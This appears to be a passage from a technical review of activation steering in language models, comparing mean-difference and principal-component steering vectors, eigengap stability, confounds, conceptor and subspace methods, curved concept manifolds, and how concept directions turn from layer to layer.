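| 36 | 27 | 1.8° | 2.4° | 0° |

When ‖μ‖² is 9.5, the principal component would be correct with unlimited data, but the eigengap is so small that the estimate from 250 pairs is 33° off. As ‖μ‖² grows, the gap widens and the two methods converge. Under the first-order formula for small errors, the principal component's error is ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² − 9) times the mean difference's, or 2.3 times when ‖μ‖² is 16.

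The first row shows that a large eigengap doesn't guarantee a good steering vector. A gap of 5 is large enough that different samples of 250 pairs would give nearly the same principal component, but that component would be the wrong direction. Someone who looked only at the eigengap would trust this vector more than the one in the second row, which is at least approaching the right direction.

### Centring removes the signal

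Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for the direction of greatest variance. Applied to the differences, this subtracts μ from every dᵢ, and the matrix becomes

M − μμᵀ = Σ_d

With the signal gone, the leading eigenvector is the direction in which the differences vary most around their average, whatever that average is. It can still point along μ if the pairs express the concept to very different degrees, because Σ_d then has a large variance in that direction. Otherwise, it need not be related to the concept.

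Implementations avoid this in different ways. *Representation Engineering* flips the sign of every other difference. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign. This leaves M unchanged and brings the average close to zero, so subtracting the average removes little of the signal. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering toolkit with two variants. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations. This leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, which average to zero, so the variant keeps the signal despite its name. The other variant applies principal component analysis directly to the differences and loses the signal if the routine subtracts the average.

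Choosing the sign afterwards doesn't fix a component that points in the wrong direction. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative activations onto the component and reverses it if the positive activations have the lower average projection. In the failure case above, the component is perpendicular to μ, so the two averages differ only through sampling noise and the chosen sign is random.

This choice arises in practice. *Dialz* (2025) presents another steering toolkit, which uses principal component analysis by default and offers the mean difference as an option.

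### How the recipes compare in experiments

Im and Li expected principal components to do badly because the direction of greatest variance may not be the one that separates the classes. Without the sign flips, their formula describes the version that discards μ. In their plot of corrigibility activations, the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component, but the mean difference and the classifier both separated the two groups.

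Across the seven behaviours, adding the steering vector gave an average accuracy on multiple-choice questions of 75% with the mean difference, 57% with the classifier and 53% with the principal component. Subtracting it, which should lower accuracy, gave averages of 18%, 28% and 41%. On refusal, adding and subtracting the principal component both left accuracy at 64%, as one would expect from a vector that has little to do with refusal.

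We would also expect this result from a vector that is too short. Im and Li gave the principal component a length of one and scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of activations along it, while the mean difference kept its natural length. They then multiplied each vector by at most 3. They note that the classifier found a similar direction to the mean difference but that its vector was much shorter. In their test on open-ended questions, where GPT-4 scored the answers, the mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. So differences in direction can't explain all of the large gaps in the multiple-choice results.

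A newer comparison, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), removes the difference in length by scaling every added vector to a fraction of the activation's own length and trying the same range of fractions for each recipe. It also uses a version of the principal component that keeps the signal, computed by subtracting the average negative activation from the positive ones and taking the leading singular vector. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the mean difference still won on all four benchmarks, but often narrowly, scoring 85 against 80 out of 100 on truthfulness and 79 against 78 on emotions.

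That fits the analysis above, in which an uncentred component is close to the mean difference whenever the signal outweighs the variance in every other direction. But the two studies also differ in models and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the narrowing came from keeping the signal and how much from equalising the lengths. Principal components can still be useful, and the risk lies in relying on the first one alone. Another baseline in the newer study, which used several components of the target examples with the number tuned for each concept, beat the plain mean difference in most settings.

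### How many examples are enough?

Braun measured how quickly the mean difference converges as pairs are added, using 36 data sets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each data set, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 for each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. On most data sets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. He used 250 pairs for his other experiments.

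These figures are somewhat flattering, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset of m pairs shares its own noise with the reference, and the reference has noise too. If s is the paired SNR, the expected similarity is about

√[ (1 + 1/(500s)) / (1 + 1/(m·s)) ]

Even if the true mean difference were zero, this similarity would approach √(m/500) for m pairs, which is 0.55 for 150 pairs. A similarity of 0.55 could therefore be due entirely to noise.

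A similarity of 0.95 is much better than that. Solving the formula for s gives a paired SNR of about 0.04. For a data set with a similarity of exactly 0.95, the vector from 150 pairs would be about 22° from the true mean difference, not the 18° that a cosine of 0.95 suggests. The error falls to about 17° with 250 pairs and about 12° with 500. Most of Braun's data sets were above the 0.95 threshold.

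An error of 17° matters little, because a vector at that angle still has 96% of its length along the true direction. Its perpendicular component may or may not affect the output. An error of this size cannot by itself eliminate a strong effect, let alone explain why steering pushes many inputs the wrong way.

Braun also found that vectors for the more steerable data sets converged faster. The formula explains this, because data sets whose differences agree in direction have a higher paired SNR and need fewer pairs. Most vectors had nearly settled by the sample size at which he measured steering, so slow convergence doesn't explain why the other data sets fail, and a few hundred more pairs wouldn't fix them.

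Results for language vectors are similar. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports how closely mean-difference vectors for whole languages, computed from small samples of the FLORES translation data set, match vectors computed from 1,000 sentences. With 100 sentences, the lowest similarity for any language, averaged over layers, ranged from about 0.96 in the Aya models to 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B was no less stable than the smaller models. The smaller samples are again part of the larger one, so the true errors are a little bigger, but 1,000 sentences look ample.

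The number of pairs matters more when the signal is weak or the researcher has only a few dozen examples. With 20 pairs and a paired SNR of 0.04, the expected error is 48°, so a poor result would be weak evidence about whether the model represents the concept as a direction.

### Errors that more examples don't remove

All of this concerns the distance between μ̂ and μ, the mean difference with unlimited examples. But μ itself may not be the direction of the intended concept. If the positive examples also tend to be longer, more formal or about a different topic, then

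μ = c + b

where c is the contribution of the concept and b that of the confound, the other property that differs between the classes. As n grows, μ̂ approaches c + b. If b is perpendicular to c and half as long, the vector ends up 27° from the concept with 250 pairs or 250,000. In the earlier failure case, answer length varied within pairs but averaged out. Here it favours one class, so averaging preserves it.

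Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, compared both kinds of faulty examples by corrupting up to 40% of the 800 training pairs for each of six behaviours. Replacing pairs with random text shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Swapping the labels of some pairs changed the direction even less but shortened the vector much more. If a fraction p of the pairs has swapped labels, the expected mean difference is (1 − 2p)μ, so mislabelling 20% of the pairs leaves 60% of the length. A larger steering strength can compensate for this.

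Replacing some pairs with examples of another behaviour did turn the vector. If a fraction p of the pairs is replaced, and the target and other behaviours have mean differences μ and w, the expected vector is (1 − p)μ + pw. It tilts towards w however many examples are used. If w is perpendicular to μ and equally long, the tilt is 6° at 10% corruption and 23° at 30%. This agrees with Anderson and colleagues' finding that steering mostly withstood corruption of 10% to 20% of the data but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. Steering with the tilted vector also produced some of the other behaviour.

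An estimator of the mean that gives less weight to points far from the centre nearly restored the original performance in most cases. It was less consistent when the two behaviours had similar directions, since the unwanted examples then look much like the wanted ones. Most other robust estimators did not help. A confound present in nearly every example would be even harder to correct, because there would be no majority of clean examples from which to estimate the mean.

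Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced such a confound for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2. They built two training sets of equal size for each concept. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They computed each steering vector as the concept's average activation minus the average over all the concept classes. With the skewed set, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, so it pointed mostly towards the topic. The steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set.

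Removing the topic component from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, so the vector had contained a usable concept direction that the confound obscured. The paper's method needs no topic labels. It projects the vector onto directions in which the target examples vary more than the examples of other concepts do, which brought the score to 0.543. The projection uses eigenvectors, so its stability again depends on an eigengap, here between the directions it keeps and those it discards.

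Changing how the direction is computed does not reliably help either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which models label one sentence as entailing or contradicting another. On the contradiction items, a model succeeded almost exactly when it answered "contradiction" and failed when it answered "entailment". A vector from failures to successes therefore necessarily captured a preference for the "contradiction" label. It pushed the model towards that label whatever the item, and the leading principal component did the same, cutting accuracy on genuine entailments to 44.2%. The proposed remedies change the data or the direction, for instance by balancing the labels among successes and failures.

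Neither of the usual checks on an estimate would detect such a confound. Vectors estimated from separate samples agree because they share the confound, and the SNR may even rise because b adds to the length of μ. To find a confound, a researcher has to test the vector on examples in which either the concept or the suspected confound is present without the other.

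## When is a concept a subspace instead of a single direction?

A mean difference is always one vector because it compares two sets of examples. But many concepts have more than two values. Kinds of animal and days of the week, for example, vary along several directions, so a method that keeps only one direction loses information.

Researchers can keep several directions by taking the top k eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. Their span can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors aren't, provided there is a large enough gap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one discarded. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, combines the Davis–Kahan theorem with the sampling error of a covariance matrix Σ computed from N examples. Up to a constant factor, the sine of the largest principal angle is on average at most

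‖Σ‖ (√(d/N) + d/N) / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

where d = tr Σ/‖Σ‖ is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance. The gaps among the top k eigenvalues don't appear, so those eigenvalues can even be equal.

### A taxonomy with tied eigenvalues

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) give a case in which theory predicts exact ties. They study words that form a hierarchy. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Their matrix M records how much more often two words appear near each other than chance predicts. Its leading eigenvectors supply the word vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

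The model assumes that each entry of M depends only on the number of steps between the two words in the tree and shrinks as that number grows. Swapping "flower" with "bird" and "tree" with "fish", along with their parents, therefore leaves M unchanged, so the flower–tree contrast and the bird–fish contrast must have the same eigenvalue. Nava and Wyart prove that the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each one either varies only with depth in the tree or contrasts the two branches below one word. They also prove that the leading eigenvalue for a broad split is at least as large as the one for a finer split.

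For the organism example they use M = 1.967 e^(−1.235 × steps), which gives these eigenvalues:

| Position | Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates | Gap to the next eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2.71 | Plants from animals | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.80 | A mixture of flower–tree and bird–fish | 0 |
| 4 | 1.80 | A different mixture of the same two contrasts | 0.07 |
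| 5 | 1.73 | General words from specific ones | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.20 | A finer contrast between the plant and animal branches | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1.06 | A finer contrast between levels | – |

Because of the tie, the third eigenvector has no meaning of its own. Keeping four eigenvectors doesn't solve the problem either, because the fifth eigenvalue is only 0.07 below the fourth. If noise E of norm 0.1 perturbs M, the bound 2‖E‖/gap guarantees that the plane spanned by the top two eigenvectors rotates by at most 13° and the subspace spanned by the top five by at most 22°. It guarantees nothing useful for k = 3 or k = 4. Based on the spectrum, keeping two or five eigenvectors is therefore better than keeping three or four.

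If a cluster of M's eigenvalues is separated from the rest by a gap γ, and ‖E‖ is less than γ, the paper's stability proposition bounds the sine of the largest principal angle between the original and perturbed subspaces by ‖E‖/γ. The bound should be 2‖E‖/γ, as in the theorem of Yu and colleagues, because γ is the gap in the original matrix only, but the argument for comparing subspaces still holds.

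Nava and Wyart therefore measure agreement with

g(k) = (1/k) × the sum of the squared cosines of the k principal angles

between the predicted and observed top-k subspaces. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/15 for random ones when a tree has 15 words. They sampled up to 5,000 such trees for each starting word. Both the word2vec vectors and those that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens matched the predictions much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. This is evidence that tied or nearly tied directions occur in a language model's vocabulary. They didn't examine activations in the middle layers or test steering.

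With the tie, we can still find a bird–fish direction by taking the mean difference between labelled examples of birds and fish. The result is arbitrary only if we search for the "third component" without labels.

### Projecting a mean difference onto a subspace

The projection method of Xenos and colleagues, called Contrastive Covariance Steering, uses labels to find both a subspace and a direction within it. For a target class t, the steps are:

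1. Compute the average activation μ_c of every concept class c, and the average of those averages, μ_G.
2. Compute the target's displacement, δ = μ_t − μ_G.
3. For each class, compute the scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples. This equals the within-class covariance plus the outer product of that class's displacement with itself.
4. Form the contrast matrix A = S_t − r S̄, where S̄ is the average scatter of the other classes and r sets how heavily to penalise it.
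5. Put the k leading eigenvectors of A into the columns of W, and let P = WWᵀ be the projection onto their span.
6. Steer with v = Pδ, scaled to a chosen fraction of each activation's length.

Here is a two-dimensional example. Suppose the target's displacement is 2 along the concept and 3 along an unrelated topic, with variance 1 in each direction around its mean. The unprojected displacement is 56° away from the concept. If the other classes have scatter 1 along the concept and 12 along the topic, then

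A = [5, 6; 6, 10] − r [1, 0; 0, 12]

With k = 1, the projected vector is 32° from the concept when r = 1 and 12° when r = 3. In the skewed-topic experiment, the projection cut the steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic to 0.071.

The method's stability depends on k. When k = 1, Pδ always points along the single eigenvector, so δ determines only its sign and length, and any instability in the eigenvector carries over to the steering vector. When k is larger, δ also selects a direction within the subspace, and near-ties among the top k eigenvalues do no harm. If the subspace tilts by an angle θ, the projected vector changes by at most ‖δ‖ sin θ. That can still be a large relative error if most of δ lay outside the original subspace.

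The method beat the other activation-steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84 out of 2 on AxBench, against 0.48 for the ordinary mean difference, and 89 against 79 out of 100 on emotions. Measuring displacement from μ_G explains part of the improvement, but Xenos and colleagues also tested the projection separately. Projecting the ordinary mean difference raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points. Describing the concept in the prompt still worked better on AxBench, scoring 1.03 on Gemma.

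### How the method chooses k

Xenos and colleagues do not report eigenvalue gaps. They choose k and r for each concept by how well the resulting vector steers, using three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation prompts and a majority vote. The selected k ranges from 1 to 32. They selected a single dimension for 17 of AxBench's 50 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 in Qwen3 8B and 16 in Gemma 2 9B.

The chosen k is not a reliable measure of a concept's dimension. For references to islands and other places, k was 1 in Llama and Gemma but 32 in Qwen. For specific names, it was 32 in Llama, 2 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. The models may really differ, but the selection is also probably noisy because AxBench has only ten prompts per concept.

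The exact k also seems to matter little. Fixing k at 32 for every concept lowered the AxBench score only from 0.78 to 0.75 in Llama and from 0.84 to 0.82 in Gemma. Fixing r at 1 as well lowered the scores to 0.61 and 0.70. These fixed settings still beat every other activation-steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations, so extra tuning doesn't explain most of the advantage. The choice of k may matter little because δ has little length along the directions near the cut-off. An unstable cut-off would then hardly affect Pδ, whatever the eigengap.

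### Weighting directions instead of cutting them off

Conceptors avoid choosing k. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix R but replaces each eigenvalue λᵢ with the weight

λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is a positive constant. As *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) explains, multiplying an activation by this matrix shrinks its components along low-variance directions instead of deleting everything after the kth.

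This removes the eigengap from the stability problem. The conceptor can be written as C = I − τ(R + τI)⁻¹. If sampling error changes R by E, then C changes by

τ (R + τI)⁻¹ E (R + E + τI)⁻¹

Covariance matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so neither inverse can stretch a vector by more than 1/τ. The change in C therefore has norm at most ‖E‖/τ, however close the eigenvalues are. In the organism example with τ = 1, the fourth and fifth eigenvectors get weights of 0.64 and 0.63, so mixing them changes C very little. A small τ makes the weights more like a hard cut-off and loosens this bound.

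Weights can be stable even when they are assigned to the wrong directions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) suggests that a spectrum dominated by a few eigenvalues indicates a low-dimensional concept, and that slowly decaying eigenvalues indicate one spread over many dimensions. But the covariance matrix also includes variation in topic, length and style, so slow decay may reflect varied examples, and a single dominant eigenvalue may come from a confound.

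### Testing how many dimensions steering needs

Another way to measure dimension is to steer with progressively larger subspaces and see when control stops improving. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let S(k) be the share of responses that show the intended change and remain coherent when the intervention uses k dimensions. A behaviour needs t dimensions if two conditions hold:

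- Monotonicity: S(k + 1) is at least S(k) for every k below t.
- Saturation: S(k) stays close to S(t) for every k above t.

Both conditions must hold for adding the behaviour and for removing it, because addition alone would show only that some vector can produce the behaviour. Removal tests whether the subspace contains what the model normally uses to produce it.

The experiments tested one, two, three and five dimensions in two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals that result from safety training, one dimension met both criteria. For refusals in general contexts, such as when the model is instructed to decline every request, five dimensions were not enough. In Llama, with one way of building the subspace, using more than three dimensions helped little in adding the behaviour, and removal still failed. In Qwen, removing more dimensions made the text incoherent.

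A single word such as "refusal" can therefore cover behaviours with different geometry. Different ways of computing the subspace gave different directions with comparable control, so the one-dimensional result doesn't imply a unique direction. The failure at five dimensions doesn't prove that six or ten would work. The subspaces may have missed the relevant directions, or the behaviour may not have a linear representation.

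Robot-control models provide a second test. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. From 15 attempts at each task, they compute one conceptor for successful attempts and another for failures. They combine these into a matrix C that favours directions with high weight in the success conceptor and low weight in the failure conceptor. Steering then replaces h with

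(1 − β)h + βCh

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

In the model π0.5, adding a single mean-difference vector produced only part of COAST's gain. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten multi-step household tasks, the vector raised the average success rate from 0.43 to 0.47, while COAST raised it to 0.80 using a separate matrix for each step of the model's computation. On seven tasks in more varied simulated kitchens, the vector raised the rate from 0.40 to 0.42, and COAST raised it to 0.55. Miao and colleagues also found that the contrast between success and failure occupied about 1% of the 1,024 activation dimensions, or roughly ten. They conclude that the relevant structure is low-dimensional but has more than one dimension.

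The spectrum supports that conclusion better than the success rates do, because the two interventions differ in more than the number of dimensions. COAST multiplies activations, whereas the mean difference shifts them all by the same vector. Each conceptor is also computed from activations centred on their own average, which removes the displacement between successes and failures that the mean difference uses. A cleaner test would keep the intervention fixed and vary only k, as Wang and colleagues did.

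### When the concept lies on a curve

Even the right subspace may not be enough to steer well, because a concept can occupy a curve inside it. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the vector from Monday to Tuesday means "one day later" only at Monday. Adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.76 units from the centre, turned back towards Wednesday instead of forward to Friday. A straight line from Monday to Thursday also leaves the circle, and its midpoint is 0.22 units from the centre.

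In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop in calendar order. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight path. Near the midpoint of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

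They also fitted a curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities and added up how far each path's outputs strayed from it. For weekdays, the total was 0.93 on the straight path and 0.34 on the curved one. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios, about 2.8 on average. Both paths end at the same activation, so linear steering can still reach the chosen day, but its outputs stray further from the fitted curve along the way. This matters whenever someone uses intermediate steering strengths.

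You can't identify such a curve from an eigengap alone. Seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 have variance 1/2 in every direction of the plane. The four corners of a square of side √2, which could represent two independent yes-or-no concepts, have the same variance, and so does a suitably sized round cloud with no curve in it. All three therefore have the same covariance matrix, eigenvalues and gaps. A large gap doesn't rule out curvature either. For points spread evenly along one-sixth of a circle, the variance along the arc's chord is about 54 times the variance across it, so the spectrum looks almost one-dimensional.

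Detecting a curve requires information that isn't in the covariance matrix, such as the order of the labels or the positions of the individual averages. Wurgaft and colleagues used principal components only to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions, and fit the loop using the known order of the days. They haven't tested the method on concepts such as sycophancy, where nobody knows the order of the examples in advance.

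## Does a concept's direction stay the same from layer to layer?

Researchers compute a steering vector from the activations of one layer. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 at layer 13, but their method doesn't guarantee that the same direction represents sycophancy at layer 14, let alone layer 24.

The Spectral Principal Path framework uses Wedin's theorem to argue that concept directions persist from layer to layer. In this account, a concept's direction is already present in the token vectors that enter the model, and the layers pass it on instead of creating it. The framework treats the step from one layer to the next as a perturbation of the matrix of activation differences, and derives a limit on how far the matrix's leading singular vector can turn in that step.

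### One layer as a perturbation

Let D be the uncentred matrix of differences at a given layer, with one row dₖ for each of M contrasting pairs. Let v₁ be its leading right singular vector, and let γ = σ₁ − σ₂ be the gap between its two largest singular values. Primed symbols denote the same quantities at the next layer.

For small changes in its input, a layer acts like a matrix, called its Jacobian. The Jacobian depends on the context, so each pair has its own. If J̄ is the average Jacobian and Eₖ is pair k's departure from it, then

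dₖ′ = J̄dₖ + Eₖdₖ + ξₖ

where ξₖ is whatever the linear approximation misses. The theorem states that

sin ∠(v₁, v₁′) ≤ σ₁(δ + √η + √ζ) / γ′

The three terms in the numerator correspond to the three parts of dₖ′:

- δ is the sine of the angle by which J̄ turns v₁. It is small if J̄ is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.
- η measures the fluctuations between contexts. With fₖ = Eₖv₁, it is the operator norm of the average of fₖfₖᵀ, or the largest mean square that the fluctuations have along any one direction.
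- ζ limits the remainders ξₖ in a similar way.

The framework's two conditions are a large singular gap and "context incoherence", which means the fluctuations don't line up. For example, if there are 80 fluctuations, each of length 0.5, √η is 0.5 when they all point the same way but 0.056 when they are all perpendicular to one another. Each context can therefore disturb the concept considerably without the disturbances adding up.

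### Where the proof needs repair

The fluctuations enter the next layer's table as rows of roughly cₖfₖ, where cₖ is the component of dₖ along v₁. Adding similar rows makes the norm of this table grow like √M, and σ₁ grows the same way. The two factors therefore cancel, and σ₁√η is the right size for the fluctuation term. This is exact only if every pair expresses the concept equally strongly. Otherwise the true term can be larger, by a factor of up to the largest |cₖ| divided by the root-mean-square of the cₖ.

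A supporting proposition in the appendix gets the normalisation wrong. For fluctuations of length one that point in random directions in d dimensions, it limits η to about 1/d + 1/√(Md), which is 0.002 for M = 80 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, where d = 4,096. But η can't be that small, because 80 vectors span at most 80 dimensions, so their mean square along some direction is at least 1/80, or 0.0125. The last line of the proof loses a factor of about 2√d. The main theorem doesn't depend on this proposition, but with 80 pairs √η can't fall below 0.11 times the typical length of a fluctuation, however random the contexts are.

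The framework's proof also uses the gap of the later layer's table alone, but Wedin's theorem requires subtracting the norm of the perturbation from that gap. The version of the theorem in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) needs no subtraction, but it measures the gap between the singular values kept in one matrix and those discarded in the other.

The proof also assumes that J̄v₁ points along the leading singular vector of DJ̄ᵀ, the table that the average Jacobian alone would produce. This can fail when D has more than one sizeable singular value. Suppose σ₁/σ₂ is 1.76, and J̄ leaves v₁ unchanged but turns v₂ into v₂ + 0.3v₁. Then δ is zero, and without fluctuations or remainders the theorem implies no rotation, but the leading singular vector turns by nearly 8°.

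Both faults can be repaired at some cost. Let μ be the operator norm of J̄ minus the identity, and let s = μ + √η + √ζ. Applying Wedin's theorem once to the whole change gives

sin ∠(v₁, v₁′) ≤ s / (γ/σ₁ − s)

provided that s is smaller than γ/σ₁. The original limit says something useful when its numerator terms sum to less than γ/σ₁. The repaired limit needs s to be less than half of that.

### The bound against the measurements

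The framework's proponents tested it on four models released in 2023 and 2024. They drew 780 concept pairs from COCO, a data set of everyday images labelled with the objects in them, used 80 samples per concept and recorded activations at the last token. The table gives their averages for varied contexts and quantities calculated from them. The last column is the smallest sum δ + √η + √ζ that keeps the observed turn within the original limit, if σ₁ is about the same in neighbouring layers.

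| Model | Mean σ₁/σ₂ | Gap as a share of σ₁ | Mean cosine between adjacent layers | Turn per layer | Smallest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.83 | 0.45 | 0.853 | 31° | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.76 | 0.43 | 0.847 | 32° | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.881 | 28° | 0.19 |
| Wizard-Vicuna 30B | 1.59 | 0.37 | 0.785 | 38° | 0.23 |

For Llama, the sum must therefore lie between 0.23 and 0.43 for the limit to be both true and informative. With the repaired limit, s must lie between 0.15 and 0.22. Nothing rules out such values, but the range is narrow.

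The evidence for context incoherence shows that the fluctuations partly cancel, but not whether their sum is small enough. The proponents divided the average length of the fluctuations by √η and got 2.7 to 2.9. This ratio would be 1 if fluctuations of equal length all pointed the same way, and 8.9 if 80 of them were mutually perpendicular. A ratio of 2.8 means that about 13% of their total mean square lies along a single direction, ten times the share for perpendicular fluctuations. But the ratio doesn't measure the fluctuations' absolute size, and the theorem depends on η itself.

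The path that the proponents describe as highly stable has a cosine of 0.85 from one layer to the next, which is a turn of about 32°. Three such turns add up to more than 90°, the largest possible angle between two lines, so the theorem can't guarantee that a direction persists through 32 layers.

The appendix's random-walk argument against this conclusion depends on a much smaller turn per layer than the one measured in Llama. If each layer turned the direction by 5.7°, the total over 32 layers would be 182° in the worst case, but only √32 × 5.7°, or about 32°, if the turns pointed in unrelated directions. The smaller total is presented there as consistent with the observed stability, but 32° is the measured turn for a single layer in Llama. When turns that large point in unrelated directions, the cosines roughly multiply. A cosine of 0.847 per layer becomes 0.26 after eight layers and 0.006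 after 31, which is no higher than the cosine expected between two random directions.

### Making the contexts alike

To test whether context incoherence matters, the proponents put the same long, nearly identical prefix before every sample. The theory predicts that the fluctuations will then line up, narrowing the gap and making the direction less stable. As predicted, the mean ratio σ₁/σ₂ fell in all four models, by 0.23 to 0.50, and so did the mean cosine between adjacent layers, by 0.06 to 0.09.

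The sizes of the changes match the theory less well. Qwen had the largest fall in the ratio, 0.50, but the smallest fall in the cosine, 0.06. In Llama, the gap shrank from 43% to 24% of σ₁. If the bound's numerator had stayed the same, the upper bound on the sine of the rotation angle would have risen by about 80%, but the sine rose by about 20%. An upper bound allows this, but the gap did not predict how much the rotation would increase. The gap also doesn't rank the models correctly by stability. In varied contexts, Mistral had the most stable direction but only the third-largest ratio.

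The shared prefix also changed the length and content of the prompts, as the proponents acknowledge. A long prefix may weaken the concept's influence on the last token, which would reduce the gap even if no fluctuations aligned. The proponents report the gap and the cosine in both conditions but not the ratio of individual to collective fluctuations, so the comparison doesn't establish that the prefix acted through the proposed mechanism. Their conclusion that incoherence is necessary for stable directions goes too far, because Wedin's theorem gives sufficient conditions for stability, not necessary ones, and the cosines stayed between 0.705 and 0.795 even with the prefix.

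None of these experiments measured steering. In a further demonstration, the proponents took a model that handles both images and text, projected its activations onto directions for honesty and fairness, and used the results to score the words it wrote. This tests only whether a direction can detect its concept.

### Comparing layers that are far apart

Comparing distant layers directly avoids having to add up angles. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made steering vectors for risk-taking in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. They used nine methods, most of them mean differences, and took the absolute value of the cosines. The cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and it fell close to chance at eight layers. The decline would be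 similar if the direction's turns were unrelated to one another, since a cosine that halves every two layers is 0.06 after eight.

One recipe was an exception: its cosine stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 even when the two layers were 14 to 16 apart. It averaged activations over responses that the model had written in a risk-seeking or cautious persona, whereas most other recipes used the activation at a single token at the end of the prompt. Averaging over many tokens might favour components that persist through the network, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

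Individual directions turned from layer to layer, but the angles between them changed much less. Two vectors that were nearly perpendicular at one layer were usually nearly perpendicular at the others. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compute cosines within each layer and then average them. Averaging each vector over the layers first gave results that differed by a factor of about eight. So a cosine between two steering vectors means little unless both come from the same layer.

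*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) covers far more cases, with 17 concepts in 29 models and about 250 pairs per concept. Henry computed the mean difference at every layer and divided each network into regions around the peaks of class separation, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. The cosine between the mean differences at a region's first and last layers averaged 0.285, a turn of 73°, and no model's average was above 0.5.

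Sampling error explains little of the 73° average turn if the estimates are about equally good at every layer. Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half. In seven models the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, which implies, by the formula for sampling error, that a 250-pair estimate is about 7° from the true mean difference. But he made this check at the layer where the classes were best separated. The signal is weaker and the estimate noisier at the start of a region, so part of the 73° may be noise. Noise could explain all of it only if the estimates from the two halves were almost perpendicular at the region's first layer. The average also depends on where the regions begin and end, because directions turn less across narrow regions.

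The cosine for a single step is less sensitive to that choice. Between the last layer of a region and the next layer, it averaged 0.828, or a turn of 34°. (Including the regions that end at the network's final layer would raise the average to 0.906, but only because that layer would be compared with itself.) The 34° turn agrees with the 28° to 38° in the table above, even though one set of numbers comes from mean differences and the other from singular vectors. So the large turns at every layer are probably not an artefact of either method. They are also hard to reconcile with the view that the layers merely pass on a direction that was there at the start.

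### How much similarity comes from addition alone?

The residual stream is a running total, so neighbouring layers should look alike even if no mechanism preserves concepts. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) calculates how similar the layers would be if every layer added an unrelated update of the same size.

The same idealisation gives a baseline for concept directions. Suppose each layer adds a new piece to the mean difference, perpendicular to all the earlier pieces and equally long. The cosine between layers l and l + 1 is then √(l/(l + 1)), which is 0.94 at layer 8 and averages 0.95 over a 32-layer model. Between layers 12 and 20, the cosine is 0.77. The measured cosines are all lower than these baseline values. Concept directions therefore turn faster than they would if every layer added a perpendicular piece of equal length, so a cosine of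 0.85 between neighbouring layers is no evidence that anything keeps the direction stable.

In 15 of the 16 models that Gahtan and colleagues measured, whole activations at different layers were more similar than the study's baseline, largely because the updates were correlated. But if the part that both classes share changes slowly, the activations can look almost unchanged from one layer to the next while the small difference between the classes turns quickly.

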